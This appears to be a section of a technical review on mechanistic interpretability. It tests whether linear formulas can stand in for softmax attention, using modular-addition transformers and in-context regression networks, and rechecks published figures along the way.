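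Each axiom has an error rate ε, the share of inputs on which the agreement may fail. Palumbo and colleagues estimate it from test data and report the upper end of a 95% confidence interval. With no failures among 80,000 formulas, for example, ε is 0.0000374. The axioms require exact agreement, so continuous values must first be sorted into discrete classes. A line never matches a sigmoid exactly, so the result depends on how large a difference still counts as agreement. In the modular-addition transformer, one component agreed perfectly under one way of forming the classes, but not at all when its values were rounded to one decimal place.

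The satisfiability transformer shows why the internal checks are useful. Its final decision depends on 34 neurons, each of which responds to formulas satisfied by particular assignments of true and false. Palumbo and colleagues compared two descriptions of these neurons. The simpler one lists the assignments that activate each neuron, and the other uses small decision trees.

| Description of the neurons | Component equivalence, ε | Component replaceability, ε |
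|---|---|---|
| Lists of assignments | 0.309 | 0.003 |
| Decision trees | 0.182 | 0.013 |

The lists were worse at predicting the neurons but better at preserving the network's answers. This is possible because the network answers "satisfiable" if any neuron is active enough, and several neurons may respond to the same formula, so a mistake about one often doesn't change the answer. A researcher who ran only the substitution test would have preferred the lists, even though they describe the neurons less accurately.

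These replaceability figures also depended on the value the researchers chose for active neurons. They counted a neuron as active above 0.5, but when they put a description into the network, they set each active neuron to 2. Without this amplification, the lists changed the answer on about 13% of formulas and the trees on about 25%. Researchers could choose the slope of a line in the same way. It should come from the least-squares fit, because searching for the slope that gives the lowest loss would turn the test into a form of training.

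The prefix axioms are meant to catch errors that accumulate across components. If every component satisfies component equivalence with an error rate of ε, the combined error rate of the first i components is only guaranteed to be at most iε. At 1% per component, this bound reaches 100% after 100 components and no longer guarantees anything.

Palumbo and colleagues demonstrated the problem by replacing each clause in the first step of their interpretation with a random one 1% of the time. A formula has ten clauses, so this affected nearly 10% of formulas. The component measures for the later steps didn't change, because each of those steps still received the network's real activations. The prefix measure for the final answer did change, with ε rising from 0.013 to 0.032. It rose by much less than 10 percentage points because many of the errors didn't affect the answer. Worst-case bounds can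 therefore greatly overestimate the combined error, so it is better to measure it than to calculate it from the parts.

### Insertion, distillation and retraining

All the tests so far insert the replacement without any further training. Only this kind of test gives direct evidence about the original mechanism, because it leaves the rest of the network unchanged. Many papers on linear attention train something after the replacement, so they test something different.

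Distillation trains only the replacement part. If it succeeds, it shows that a part of the new form can reproduce the original's outputs on this data. But the new part may have its own parameters and compute those outputs in a different way. The distilled linear attention layers in studies of in-context regression provide this kind of evidence.

*Flexformer* (2026) shows that the result of a substitution can depend heavily on how the replacement is trained. It replaces the softmax attention in RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, with linear attention, which applies a function called a kernel to queries and keys separately before combining them. With two fixed kernels, performance dropped severely even after fine-tuning. Two learnable kernels, trained to reproduce the softmax's attention weights, recovered nearly all of the original performance, and one surpassed it on a test of grammatical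 acceptability. But these kernels can be nonlinear functions of the queries and keys, so the result doesn't show that a line fits RoBERTa's softmax.

Retraining the whole network lets the other layers adapt too, so success shows only that a network with linear parts could do the task. When *From Sparsity to Simplicity* (2026) replaces every attention layer of a network, it trains only the replacements for 200 epochs (passes through the data) and then the whole network for another 100. To compare layers, it replaces one group at a time and trains only that group for 50 epochs, so that changes elsewhere can't hide a bad replacement.

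Balogh's experiments show how retraining can make a substitution look more successful than it is. He replaced four middle layers of GPT-2 Medium with linear maps, then trained the rest of the network on Wikipedia text.

| Version of GPT-2 Medium | Change in perplexity on Wikipedia text |
|---|---|
| Four linear layers, no training | +17.9% |
| The same after 2,000 training steps | −10.2% |
| The same after further training | −13.5% |
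| Original layers, trained for as long | −14.8% |

Ordinary fine-tuning of the unaltered network (last row) improved it slightly more than replacing the four layers with linear ones did, so the gain came from the extra training, not from removing the nonlinearity. Balogh also reports a version that beats this control, with an improvement of 17.3%, but it learns to blend each original layer with its linear replacement, so it still contains the nonlinear layers. These training experiments cover only one model and only its MLP layers, not attention or gates.

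Anyone who retrains a network after a substitution should also report the result from before the retraining and, as a control, train the original network for the same time on the same data.

### Shifted inputs

A held-out split from the same source as the fitting data can reveal overfitting, but its pre-activations cover much the same range. The researcher should also test the line on inputs that differ from the fitting data in a known way, such as longer sequences, another kind of text or deeper nesting.

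The result can depend heavily on the test data. Immediately after Balogh inserted the four linear layers, perplexity rose by 17.9% on Wikipedia text but by 36.7% on LAMBADA, a collection of passages from fiction. After 2,000 steps of further training on Wikipedia text, the rise on LAMBADA was still 38.6%. In the house-price experiment, Eshbaugh's linearity score fell from about 0.65 to 0.29 for the lowest incomes.

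*Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* reduced the bracket transformer's keys and queries to four dimensions. The simplified model's predictions matched the original's almost every time on familiar bracket structures but often differed on unfamiliar ones, where the original remained nearly perfect.

When a line fails on shifted inputs, recording the new pre-activations helps explain why. They may have moved to another part of the curve without spreading out much. If so, a line fitted there should work, with a different slope and intercept. The function is then nearly linear in each setting, but no single line fits both. If a refitted line also fails while a cubic or hard step succeeds, the network probably relies on curvature or saturation that it didn't use on the original data. The constant baseline also needs to be rerun on the shifted data, because a head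 that hardly matters for short inputs may be essential for long ones.

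## A transformer that adds modulo 113

Nanda and colleagues found products of terms from two tokens in a small transformer that does modular addition. This network has gone through all the steps described so far, from recording the inputs to running the altered network. Its attention softmax reduces to a sigmoid, a line fits that sigmoid well, and replacing the sigmoid with the line slightly lowers the network's loss. The network has only 12,769 possible inputs, and the paper reports enough coefficients to check its figures against one another.

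### The task and the network

Each input is two whole numbers, a and b, from 0 to 112, followed by an equals sign. The network must predict the remainder when a + b is divided by 113, so the answer for 70 and 50 is 7. It has one layer with four attention heads and an MLP of 512 ReLU neurons, and it outputs its answer at the equals sign. Nanda and colleagues trained it on 30% of the pairs with strong weight decay and measured the test loss on the rest. It memorised the training pairs early but failed on the others until about epoch 10,000, when the test loss fell steeply (a delay known as grokking). The final test loss was 2.41 × 10⁻⁷.

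The trained network treats each number as an angle. At frequency k, the number a has the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113, so the angle goes round the circle k times as a runs through its 113 values. The network relies on five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. For each of them, the embedding (the matrix that turns tokens into vectors) supplies the sine and cosine of wa and wb. Attention and the MLP then combine these waves according to the angle-addition formulas:

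cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

Finally, the output matrices give each candidate answer c a logit that is roughly a weighted sum of cos(w(a + b − c)) over the five frequencies. Every cosine in the sum equals 1 when c is correct. A single frequency would barely distinguish some wrong answers from the right one. At frequency 14, an answer off by 8 has a cosine of 0.998, but at frequency 35 the same answer has a cosine of −0.990.

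The angle-addition formulas require multiplying a wave in a by a wave in b. The embedding and output steps are linear and can't do this, so attention, the ReLU neurons, or both must compute the products.

### From a softmax to a difference of two waves

From the equals sign, each head can attend to a, b and the equals sign itself. The equals sign receives only 0.1% to 0.4% of the attention on average, and removing that share does not affect performance. The softmax therefore reduces to one over a and b, and the weight on a is a sigmoid of the difference between their scores.

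The query always comes from the equals sign, so it never changes. Each head's score for a number is then a fixed value from a list of 113 entries, which we can call C[0] to C[112]. The positions of a and b could also add a constant to the score difference. But Balcells (2024), in *Grokking Modular Addition*, found that every head in what appears to be the same network gives a and b almost equal attention on average, so the constant must be small. The best line then has an intercept of 0.5:

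weight on a = σ(C[a] − C[b]) ≈ 0.5 + m(C[a] − C[b])

Nanda and colleagues found that each head's list of scores is close to a single wave. If so, the line turns the difference of two score waves into a weight of the form

0.5 + A[cos(wa + θ) − cos(wb + θ)]

with an amplitude A and a phase θ for each head.

| Head | Frequency | Variance of the scores explained by one wave | Amplitude A of the weight | Frequencies in the values |
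|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35 | 99.0% | 0.295 | almost only 35 |
| 1 | 42 | 95.2% | 0.273 | all five |
| 2 | 52 | 99.1% | 0.294 | almost only 52 |
| 3 | 42 | 92.4% | 0.263 | all five |

The amplitudes follow from the sine and cosine coefficients in the paper. For head 0, the coefficients are −0.26 and −0.14, so the amplitude is √(0.26² + 0.14²) = 0.295.

### How linear weights produce the products

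With a linear weight, we can write out what head 0 or head 2 adds to the network. Let α = wa + θ and β = wb + θ, and let v_a and v_b be the value vectors of the two numbers. The head's output is

0.5(v_a + v_b) + A(cos α − cos β)(v_a − v_b)

In these two heads the values are waves of the same frequency as the scores, so each value vector has one component proportional to the sine of the angle and one proportional to its cosine. The second term of the output then contains

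(cos α − cos β)(sin α − sin β) = ½ sin 2α + ½ sin 2β − sin(α + β)

(cos α − cos β)² = 1 + ½ cos 2α + ½ cos 2β − cos(α + β) − cos(α − β)

The first line contains the sine of the summed angle, one of the two quantities the algorithm needs. The second contains the cosine of the summed angle, but also an equally large cosine of the difference, which later layers have to remove. Both lines also contain waves at twice the original frequency. A head of this kind therefore supplies useful products but doesn't complete the angle-addition formula.

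Most of its output isn't a product at all. With A = 0.295 and sine and cosine components of equal size, the plain sum 0.5(v_a + v_b) makes up about 74% of the variance of the output. The sine and cosine of the summed angle make up about 13%, and the other product terms the rest. (These shares are new calculations, not taken from the paper.)

The heads also supply clean products for only two of the five frequencies. Balcells sorted the MLP neurons by the frequency they respond to most and counted 44 for frequency 14, 93 for 35, 145 for 41, 87 for 42 and 64 for 52. Of these 433 neurons, 276 belong to the three frequencies without clean products, where the ReLU has to do the multiplying.

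The ReLU can produce a product of two waves from their sum because it is nonlinear. For example, ReLU(0.5 + cos x + cos y) contains the product cos x cos y with a coefficient of about 0.43, even though its input contains no product. The network therefore doesn't need to multiply in its attention layer to do the task.

### Checking the published figures

Nanda and colleagues report that the score differences range from roughly −5 to 5 and that the best line explains 97.5% of the sigmoid's variance. They call this close fit striking because the range is fairly wide. However, the reported range and percentage are slightly inconsistent. The difference between two equal waves has a known distribution, so one can calculate the best line for any range. The table gives new calculations rather than published figures.

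| Range of score differences | Best slope | R² of the line | Amplitude A of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 to 3 | 0.184 | 0.982 | 0.276 |
| −3.5 to 3.5 | 0.170 | 0.973 | 0.298 |
| −5 to 5 | 0.136 | 0.942 | 0.340 |

An R² of 0.975 corresponds to waves with a range of about ±3.4, whereas waves that reached ±5 would give an R² of only about 0.94. The amplitudes of heads 0 and 2 independently support the smaller range, since ±5 would require an amplitude of 0.34 instead of 0.295. The stated range was probably a loose description. The scores are also not perfect waves, so a few pairs may lie outside the waves' range.

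Even an input range of ±3.4 extends beyond the nearly straight part of the sigmoid. The sigmoid's output runs from about 0.03 to 0.97 and is below 0.1 or above 0.9 for about a quarter of all pairs. The fitted line runs from −0.09 to 1.09 and falls below 0 or rises above 1 for about one pair in ten. It fits as well as it does because most pairs lie nearer the middle and its slope is about 0.17. The tangent at zero, which has a slope of 0.25, would explain less than 80% of the variance.

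A line explains 97.5% of the variance in the sigmoid, but would explain only 66% for a hard step over the same inputs, so the high R² is not due to clustered inputs either.

Nanda and colleagues also fitted the wave formula directly to the attention weights and report that it explains 99.03%, 98.49%, 99.07% and 97.91% of the variance in heads 0 to 3. The figures for heads 0 and 2 are higher than the sigmoid's curvature makes possible. Even if the scores formed a perfect wave with a range of ±3.4, the formula would explain at most 97.5% of the variance in the weights.

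The likely reason is that these percentages count the constant 0.5 as part of what the formula explains. Calculating them this way from the amplitudes and score fits above reproduces all four figures to within about 0.1 percentage points. If variance is measured around the mean, as is usual for R², the formula would explain between 91% and 97% of it, which is still a good fit but less exact than the published percentages suggest.

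### How much the substitution shows

Nanda and colleagues then replaced the sigmoid with its best linear fit. The test loss fell 12%, from 2.41 × 10⁻⁷ to 2.12 × 10⁻⁷. They took this as validation that the linear formula fully describes the attention weights.

At such a small loss, a 12% drop reflects only a tiny change in the network's output. The loss for one pair is approximately the sum of e^(−gap) over the 112 wrong answers, where the gap is the correct answer's logit minus the wrong answer's. If all the gaps were equal, the line would have widened them from 19.96 to 20.08, or about 0.6%. But a pair with a gap of 15 contributes about 150 times as much to the average loss as a pair with a gap of 20, so a few difficult pairs could account for the whole drop.

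Elsewhere, the paper treats much larger changes as negligible. When Nanda and colleagues removed the skip connection around the MLP (the path by which the attention layer's output bypasses it), the loss rose to 9.12 × 10⁻⁷. That change in the typical gap is about ten times as large, but accuracy stayed the same, and they concluded that they could ignore the connection.

Half of the heads could hardly have failed the test. The scores of heads 1 and 3 are almost exactly opposite, so when head 1 receives a difference d, head 3 receives approximately −d. Their value vectors are almost the same. Since σ(d) + σ(−d) = 1 for every d, their combined output is

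[σ(d) + σ(−d)]v_a + [σ(−d) + σ(d)]v_b = v_a + v_b

and the sigmoid has dropped out. A line through 0.5 gives the same result, but so do a hard step and a constant weight of 0.5. In the paper's coefficients the cancellation is nearly complete, and the two weights on a add up to within about 0.02 of 1. Nanda and colleagues conclude that these heads simply strengthen the waves from the embedding. They suspect that weight decay keeps the embedding small and that the network uses two heads to make up for it.

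Only heads 0 and 2, then, provide a real test of the linear approximation. The paper doesn't report a baseline that fixes their weights at 0.5. It does report that setting the attention heads' output to zero raised the loss to 24.3, compared with ln 113, or 4.7, for random guessing. But that run doesn't isolate the sigmoid's effect, because a and b reach the equals sign only through attention. With the heads' output at zero, the network gives the same logits for every pair. Fixed weights of 0.5 would still deliver the sum of the two value vectors, from which the ReLU neurons could compute products.

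Balcells's experiments give a rough idea of how much fixing the weights of heads 0 and 2 could hurt the model. Removing the contribution of all neurons tuned to frequency 35 raised the average loss over all pairs to 0.0005, and doing the same for frequency 52 raised it to 0.024. Fixing the weights of head 0 would mainly disturb frequency 35, and fixing those of head 2 would mainly disturb frequency 52. Either change would probably leave nearly all the answers correct, so accuracy alone would be a poor measure for this control, and the researcher would have to compare losses or logits.

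For 433 of the 512 neurons, a polynomial of degree two in the sines and cosines of a single frequency explains over 85% of the variance in activation. In a second substitution, Nanda and colleagues replaced all 433 activations with their polynomials, and the loss rose by 3%, to 2.48 × 10⁻⁷. The polynomials take a and b directly as inputs, so for these neurons they replace everything upstream, including attention. The result is good evidence that the network needs little beyond products of two waves, but it does not show where the products arise, because a ReLU acting on plain sums could give the same result.

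Keeping only the parts of these polynomials that form the sine or cosine of w(a + b) reduced the loss by 77%, to 5.54 × 10⁻⁸. This suggests a reason for the smaller drop with the linear sigmoid: the line leaves out the waves at three times the frequency and other mixtures that the sigmoid's curvature adds and the algorithm doesn't use. The explanation fits the proposed mechanism, but a 0.13 change in the logit gap isn't enough to establish it.

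Nanda and colleagues repeated much of their analysis on networks with other random seeds, two layers or different moduli. With weight decay, every network that generalised used some version of the same angle-addition algorithm, although the frequencies differed. The repeated analyses covered the neurons and logits, but the 97.5% fit and the 12% drop in loss are results for the main network only.

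### The clock and the pizza

A network can also learn the task with attention weights that never vary. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained one-layer transformers to add modulo 59, some with ordinary attention and others with every attention weight fixed at 1. With fixed weights, each head passed on v_a + v_b, exactly what heads 1 and 3 do together in the network of Nanda and colleagues. Both kinds of transformer reached 100% accuracy.

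Zhong and colleagues call the algorithm with products in attention the clock, because it adds two angles like the positions of a clock hand. They found a different algorithm in the network with fixed attention and named it the pizza. It starts from the sum of the two embedded points:

cos(wa) + cos(wb) = 2 cos(w(a − b)/2) cos(w(a + b)/2)

sin(wa) + sin(wb) = 2 cos(w(a − b)/2) sin(w(a + b)/2)

The sum points at half the required angle or in the opposite direction. So the sums for all pairs with the same answer lie on one line through the centre of the circle, and the network has to identify that line.

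To get from half the angle to the full angle, the network uses absolute values, which ReLU neurons can supply because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The simplest version relies on the approximation

|cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t

The approximation |cos θ| − |sin θ| ≈ cos 2θ is exact at 0°, 45° and 90°, but at 22.5° it gives 0.54 instead of 0.71. Trained networks combine more terms and get closer to the cosine. Zhong and colleagues analyzed one network in which 44 hidden units handled a single circle, and the units' combined output closely matched the required cosine.

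The two algorithms predict different logits:

clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor makes the pizza algorithm unreliable when a and b lie on opposite sides of the circle, because the two points nearly cancel. Zhong and colleagues reduced the fixed-attention network's embedding to one circle at a time and compared its logits with each formula. The pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance and the clock formula about 75%. With one circle, the network's accuracy was 32.8%, and it failed at particular values of a − b, as the pizza formula predicts. With three circles, it reached 91.4%, since pairs that cancel on one circle usually don't on another. The network with ordinary attention reached 100% with three circles.

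Zhong and colleagues also trained networks with attention weights partway between the fixed and the learned ones. As the learned part grew, the networks switched fairly abruptly from pizza-like to clock-like behaviour. Wider networks needed a larger learned part before they switched, and adding an equals sign to the input hardly changed the results. Ordinary attention made the clock more likely, but after several attempts they trained a pizza-like network of width 1,024 with it.

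These experiments show that the constant baseline is a serious alternative for this task. They don't supply the missing control, because networks that train with fixed attention can adapt their other weights to it. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) has a closer set-up, with uniform-attention experiments on addition modulo 113 in a transformer of the same dimensions. But it lists optimiser settings for those experiments, which indicates that these networks also trained with uniform attention from the start.

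Another substitution by Zhong and colleagues gives a comparison for the 12% drop. They removed the second ReLU from a network with two ReLU layers and no attention, because most inputs to that ReLU were positive. Accuracy stayed at 100%, and the loss fell by 5%, from 6.20 × 10⁻⁷ to 5.89 × 10⁻⁷, even though the replacement was exact for most inputs. At losses this small, a shift of a few per cent in either direction is weak evidence about the mechanism.

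### Whether trained networks use the clock at all

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, argue that the two algorithms are really one, and that the clock does not occur in networks trained in the usual way. They examine what each MLP neuron receives before its ReLU. If attention had computed the sine and cosine of the summed angle, these pre-activations would contain products of waves in a and b. Instead, they find that the pre-activations in the first layer are close to plain sums:

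cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ′)

Neurons of this form can provably produce only two shapes, given certain symmetry conditions on the phases. If the phases φ and φ′ of each neuron are equal, the pre-activations of all the neurons at one frequency form a disc, the shape produced by adding two points on a circle. Otherwise, they form a torus. Neither shape is the circle that the clock would produce.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues checked which shape occurs in a clock network and a pizza network that they downloaded from Zhong and colleagues' published work. In both networks, two dimensions captured more than 99% of the variance of the pre-activations at one frequency, and the points formed a disc. The clock network's neurons also responded most strongly when a was close to b, which Zhong and colleagues had considered a sign of a pizza network.

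An earlier paper, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), similarly describes both networks as versions of one approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem, in which each group of neurons narrows the answer to a set of evenly spaced candidates. In the pizza network, for example, a neuron at frequency 15 that responds to a number also responds to the numbers 4 above and below it, because 59/15 is about 3.9.

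Part of the disagreement comes from measuring at different points. Nanda and colleagues fitted their degree-two polynomials to the neurons' outputs, after the ReLU, whereas the plain sums describe the neurons' inputs. The two descriptions are compatible because a ReLU turns a sum of waves into a function that contains products. Similarly, Zhong and colleagues classified networks mainly by their logits and by how the logits respond to small changes in the embeddings. The logits of their clock network hardly depend on a − b, although its neurons do, and the disc alone doesn't explain that difference.

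The dispute is over the claim that the network gets its answer from products formed by linear attention weights. It doesn't affect the fit of the line, because the sigmoid is close to linear over the range of scores in Nanda and colleagues' network, whatever the rest of the network does. If nearly everything that reaches the neurons is a plain sum, the attention products can play only a small part, and the ReLUs do most of the multiplying. The calculation for heads 0 and 2 also suggests this, since about three quarters of the variance in their output would remain if the weights were constant.

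But a small share of the variance can still matter to the loss, and the networks in the dispute add modulo 59, not 113. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), which studies modular multiplication, keeps the older account and attributes the angle-addition formulas to attention and the MLP together. Fixing heads 0 and 2 at 0.5 in the original network would help decide between the two views. If attention does an important part of the multiplying, the loss should rise well above 2 × 10⁻⁷, and most of the rise should come from the logit components at frequencies 35 and 52.

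## Attention layers that learn regression from their context

The softmax in the modular-addition network divides attention between two tokens, but a line can also describe attention over dozens or hundreds. The best-studied cases are networks that learn a regression from their input sequence. In these networks, attention with a linear formula in place of the softmax can carry out a step of gradient descent, the standard method of fitting a model by moving its parameters in the direction that lowers the error.

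*Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* uses the following task. Each input is a sequence of vectors s₁, s₂, …, the successive states of a system that evolves as

sₜ₊₁ = W sₜ + noise

W is a random orthogonal matrix, which rotates or reflects a vector without changing its length. After each state, the transformer predicts the next one. Every sequence has a new W, so the transformer can't store it in its weights and has to estimate it from the states so far.

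### One layer as one step of gradient descent

Let Φ be an estimate of W. Its squared error on the transitions seen before time t is

E(Φ) = ½ Σᵢ |sᵢ₊₁ − Φsᵢ|²

and the gradient of this error is −Σᵢ (sᵢ₊₁ − Φsᵢ)sᵢᵀ. One step of gradient descent from Φ = 0, with learning rate η, gives Φ = η Σᵢ sᵢ₊₁sᵢᵀ. Applying this estimate to the current state gives the prediction

Φsₜ = η Σᵢ (sᵢ · sₜ) sᵢ₊₁

This is exactly the output of an attention head without a softmax. The query is the current state sₜ, the keys are the earlier states sᵢ, the values are ηsᵢ₊₁, and each attention weight is the raw score. If gradient descent starts from another matrix Φ₀, the values become η(sᵢ₊₁ − Φ₀sᵢ) and the layer adds its output to the initial prediction Φ₀sₜ.

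For example, suppose W turns the state by 90 degrees at each step, so that the states are (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0), (0, −1) and (1, 0) again. The scores of the first four states with the fifth are 1, 0, −1 and 0. The head therefore adds the state that followed the first and subtracts the state that followed the third, which gives (0, 1) − (0, −1) = (0, 2). Multiplying by η = 0.5 gives the prediction (0, 1), which is the correct next state.

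A softmax can't subtract, but it can come close to the same result. With these scores, its weights are 0.53, 0.20, 0.07 and 0.20, and its output is (0, 0.46). The first-order expansion at equal scores gives (0, 0.50). The expansion's constant term is the average of the values, which is zero here because the states go all the way round the circle. Multiplying the output by about 2 later would give the right answer.

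Trained linear layers do learn this solution. When each token already contained the current state and the previous one, one linear attention layer reached the same test loss as one step of gradient descent with the best learning rate and starting matrix. Averaging the layer's weight products with those of the theoretical construction hardly changed the loss.

Deeper linear networks are harder to interpret. In a six-layer network, 16 numbers per head could replace 3,200 with almost no loss of performance, but the resulting formula could not be matched exactly to a known algorithm. The paper's best explanation is that the layers reduce the error while making the states vary more equally in different directions. Plain gradient descent is slow when this variation is uneven, but once it is even, a single step gives nearly the least-squares solution.

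Two observations support this account. Linear decoders could read both the next state and the evened-out current state more accurately from later layers. The network's loss closely matched that of the proposed algorithm run for as many steps as the network had layers. The researchers had tuned the algorithm for low loss, not to imitate the network. But equal losses don't show that the two make the same predictions.

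The result also depends on the task. When every sequence had the same W, a single linear layer did far better than one step of gradient descent, its weights showed less structure, and the decoders detected little sign of the algorithm. The network had apparently stored W in its weights.

### Replacing softmax layers one at a time

The same paper then examined ordinary transformers with seven softmax attention layers. Each token contained only one state, so the network had to bring consecutive states together itself. The first layer does this by copying. Its heads put their full weight on the current token or the previous one, regardless of the states.

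To test whether the softmax layers behave linearly, the researchers trained transformers on states with 4, 6, 10, 20, 40 and 60 components, using sequences four times as long as the number of components. They then replaced one attention layer at a time with a linear layer distilled from its recorded outputs, and measured the loss on new sequences.

From the second layer on, the altered network's loss moved closer to the original's as the dimension grew, and at high dimensions it was almost as low. The first layer's linear replacement did not improve with dimension.

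Copying from one position requires a saturated softmax. A head needs a score gap of about 10 to put 99% of its weight on one of 240 tokens when the others have equal scores. If the scores took only two values, a line could fit the softmax weights perfectly. But the position codes in these transformers are sine waves, so neighbouring positions tend to have similar scores. A softmax can turn a modest lead in score into nearly all the weight, while a linear layer gives the neighbours substantial weights too.

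The first layer's attention weights hardly depend on the states, however, so fixing each weight at its average for that position would probably preserve the layer's behaviour.

The replacements are distilled layers, not lines fitted to the original scores, so they could produce the same outputs from different scores. This is less likely given that the distilled weights looked very similar to the originals in a small two-layer transformer with one head. But that comparison covers only one model and was made by eye.

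The layer's output can also be linear when its attention weights are not, as happens with Gaussian tokens in a long context. In this experiment the context grew from 16 to 240 states as the dimension increased, so either change could have caused the improvement. The researchers replaced only one layer at a time, so they did not test whether the errors would build up if all six later layers were made linear at once.

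A more direct test would keep the original queries, keys and values, replace only the softmax with its expansion at equal scores, and compare the result with a constant baseline for each layer.

### Regression or retrieval

The linear account competes with an older explanation of how transformers learn from their context, the induction head. This mechanism, which researchers first found in small language models, finds an earlier token like the current one and predicts that whatever followed it will follow again. Both explanations require a first layer that copies the previous token, but they differ on what happens after that layer.

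For continuous states, retrieval of this kind predicts

Σᵢ sᵢ₊₁ softmax(β sᵢ · sₜ)ᵢ

where β controls how selective the head is. At a large β, the head copies what followed the single best match. At a small β, the softmax is close to linear and the output is the average of the values plus a term proportional to the gradient-descent prediction. (The states here average roughly to zero, so centring the scores makes little difference.) The same formula therefore covers both explanations, and the size of the scores decides between them.

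*Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* compared how well regularised least squares and softmax retrieval should work as the dimension grows, with four states of context per dimension. The error of regularised least squares hardly changed, while that of softmax retrieval grew even with the best β for each dimension.

A rough calculation shows why retrieval works poorly. If the states were independent random directions, the best match among 16 states in four dimensions would typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.8 with the current state, compared with only about 0.36 for the best match among 240 states in 60 dimensions. Because W preserves angles, the state that followed the best match has the same similarity to the correct answer, apart from noise. Least squares can use every earlier transition to estimate W, so it doesn't need a close match.

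This comparison explains why training would favour regression on high-dimensional states, but it doesn't measure what any particular head does. It also has little bearing on text, where the same token often recurs exactly and retrieval can work well in any dimension.

Another experiment tested the trained transformers on a task they had not been trained on. The sequence consisted of independent pairs, x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂ and so on, with yᵢ = Wxᵢ. A first layer that joins each token to the next correctly joins x₁ to y₁, but it also joins y₁ to x₂, which are unrelated. The transformer's error briefly rose before it fell, and least squares applied to the same mixture of correct and false pairs produced a similar error curve. Training a single separator token to go between the pairs improved the predictions considerably.

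The rise in error is good evidence for the copying layer, since the mechanism explains a specific mistake on unfamiliar inputs. It is weaker evidence that the network performs regression rather than retrieval, because an induction head would receive the same false pairs.

### Two heads of opposite sign

The output of a single softmax head includes a constant term, the average of the values, which is rarely exactly zero. The example of the rotating state concealed this problem. He, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified*, found that opposing heads in trained transformers cancel this term.

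He et al. trained transformers with a single softmax attention layer to do linear regression, starting from random weights. Each sequence contains 40 examples, each with five inputs x and an answer y = b · x plus noise with variance 0.1, followed by a new input x_q whose answer the network has to predict. The coefficients b change with every sequence. The researchers found that two numbers, ω and μ, could describe each head. The head gives example i a score of ω xᵢ · x_q, and multiplies its weighted average of the answers by μ.

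With two heads, the network learned values of ω near 0.13 and −0.13, and values of μ near 3.5 and −3.5. If the scores are small, the expansion at equal scores gives

positive head: μ[ȳ + (ω/n) Σᵢ yᵢ(xᵢ − x̄) · x_q]

negative head: −μ[ȳ − (ω/n) Σᵢ yᵢ(xᵢ − x̄) · x_q]

where ω and μ are now the positive values, and x̄ and ȳ are the averages over the n examples. Adding the two outputs removes ȳ and doubles the rest:

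prediction ≈ (2μω/n) Σᵢ yᵢ(xᵢ − x̄) · x_q

This is one step of gradient descent from zero on the centred inputs, with learning rate 2μω. The more precise learned values, 0.1267 and 3.5006, give a learning rate of 0.887. For noise variance σ² and d inputs, He and colleagues derive an optimal rate of 1/(1 + (1 + σ²)d/n), which is 0.879 here.

In the modular-addition network, heads 1 and 3 also have opposite scores, but their values are the same, so the part that varies cancels and the constant part remains. Here the values are opposite too, so the constant part cancels and the part that varies remains.

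The subtraction also removes the softmax's quadratic term and every other even power of ω, because changing the sign of ω swaps the two heads. The pair therefore regains the symmetry that makes a sigmoid easier to approximate than a softmax over many tokens. For many Gaussian scores with standard deviation s, the difference between the two heads' weights is proportional to sinh(x), where x is a token's centred score in the positive head. Stein's lemma then gives

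R² = s² / sinh(s²)

| Standard deviation of scores | R² for one head's weights | R² for the difference between two heads |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.969 | 0.999 |
| 0.5 | 0.880 | 0.990 |
| 1 | 0.582 | 0.851 |
| 2 | 0.075 | 0.147 |

These figures and the estimates in the next two paragraphs are new calculations. For a typical query, the scores in the two-head network have a standard deviation of 0.28. A line explains about 96% of the variance of each head's weights, but 99.9% of the variance of the difference between the two heads' weights.

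A network with one head can't use such small scores. To reach the same learning rate with ω = 0.127, it would need a μ of about 7, which would also multiply ȳ by 7. Because ȳ, the average of 40 answers, has a standard deviation of 0.17 around zero, this term alone would add a typical error of 1.2, more than the standard deviation of the correct answers (1). The trained one-head network learned ω = 0.52 and μ = 1.42. These values keep the constant term small but spread the scores more widely, and a line explains only about 47% of the variance of its weights.

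The one-head network made larger errors than the networks with two or more heads, which all performed almost identically. One four-head network had one positive head, two negative heads that split the negative contribution between them, and one head that contributed nothing. The multi-head networks all did nearly as well as gradient descent with the same learning rate, but worse than optimally tuned ridge regression.

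He and colleagues also explain why the scores end up small. Using an approximation to the loss, they show that a pair of opposite heads does best in the limit where ω goes to zero and μ grows to compensate, so training pushes the softmax towards its linear range. In the experiments, ω first grew and then shrank. It stopped short of zero because the loss is nearly flat in that direction, and its final value depends on the training settings.

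### Other activation functions

If the network uses only the linear part of the exponential, other functions with a similar slope near zero should work too. He and colleagues trained two-head networks that replaced eˣ with 1 + tanh(x), 1 + Cx or (1 + Cx)², with C set to 0.5, 0.8 or 1. The networks still divided by the sum, so the attention weights added up to one.

All of these networks learned one positive and one negative head. Their prediction errors closely matched those of gradient descent, though the networks with quadratic functions deviated slightly on short contexts.

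| Function (C = 1) | ω | μ | Learning rate from the slope at zero | Learning rate from the average slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| eˣ (softmax) | 0.127 | 3.50 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| 1 + tanh(x) | 0.150 | 3.34 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| 1 + x | 0.198 | 2.22 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| (1 + x)² | 0.145 | 1.74 | 1.01 | 0.92 |

He and colleagues report the first learning rate, which uses the tangent at zero and varies by about 15% between functions. The last column, a new calculation, divides the average slope over a typical query's scores by the average of f. This measure corresponds to the best linear fit in a long context, and it puts the four networks within about 5% of one another. Even at these small scores, the best line describes the networks better than the tangent does.

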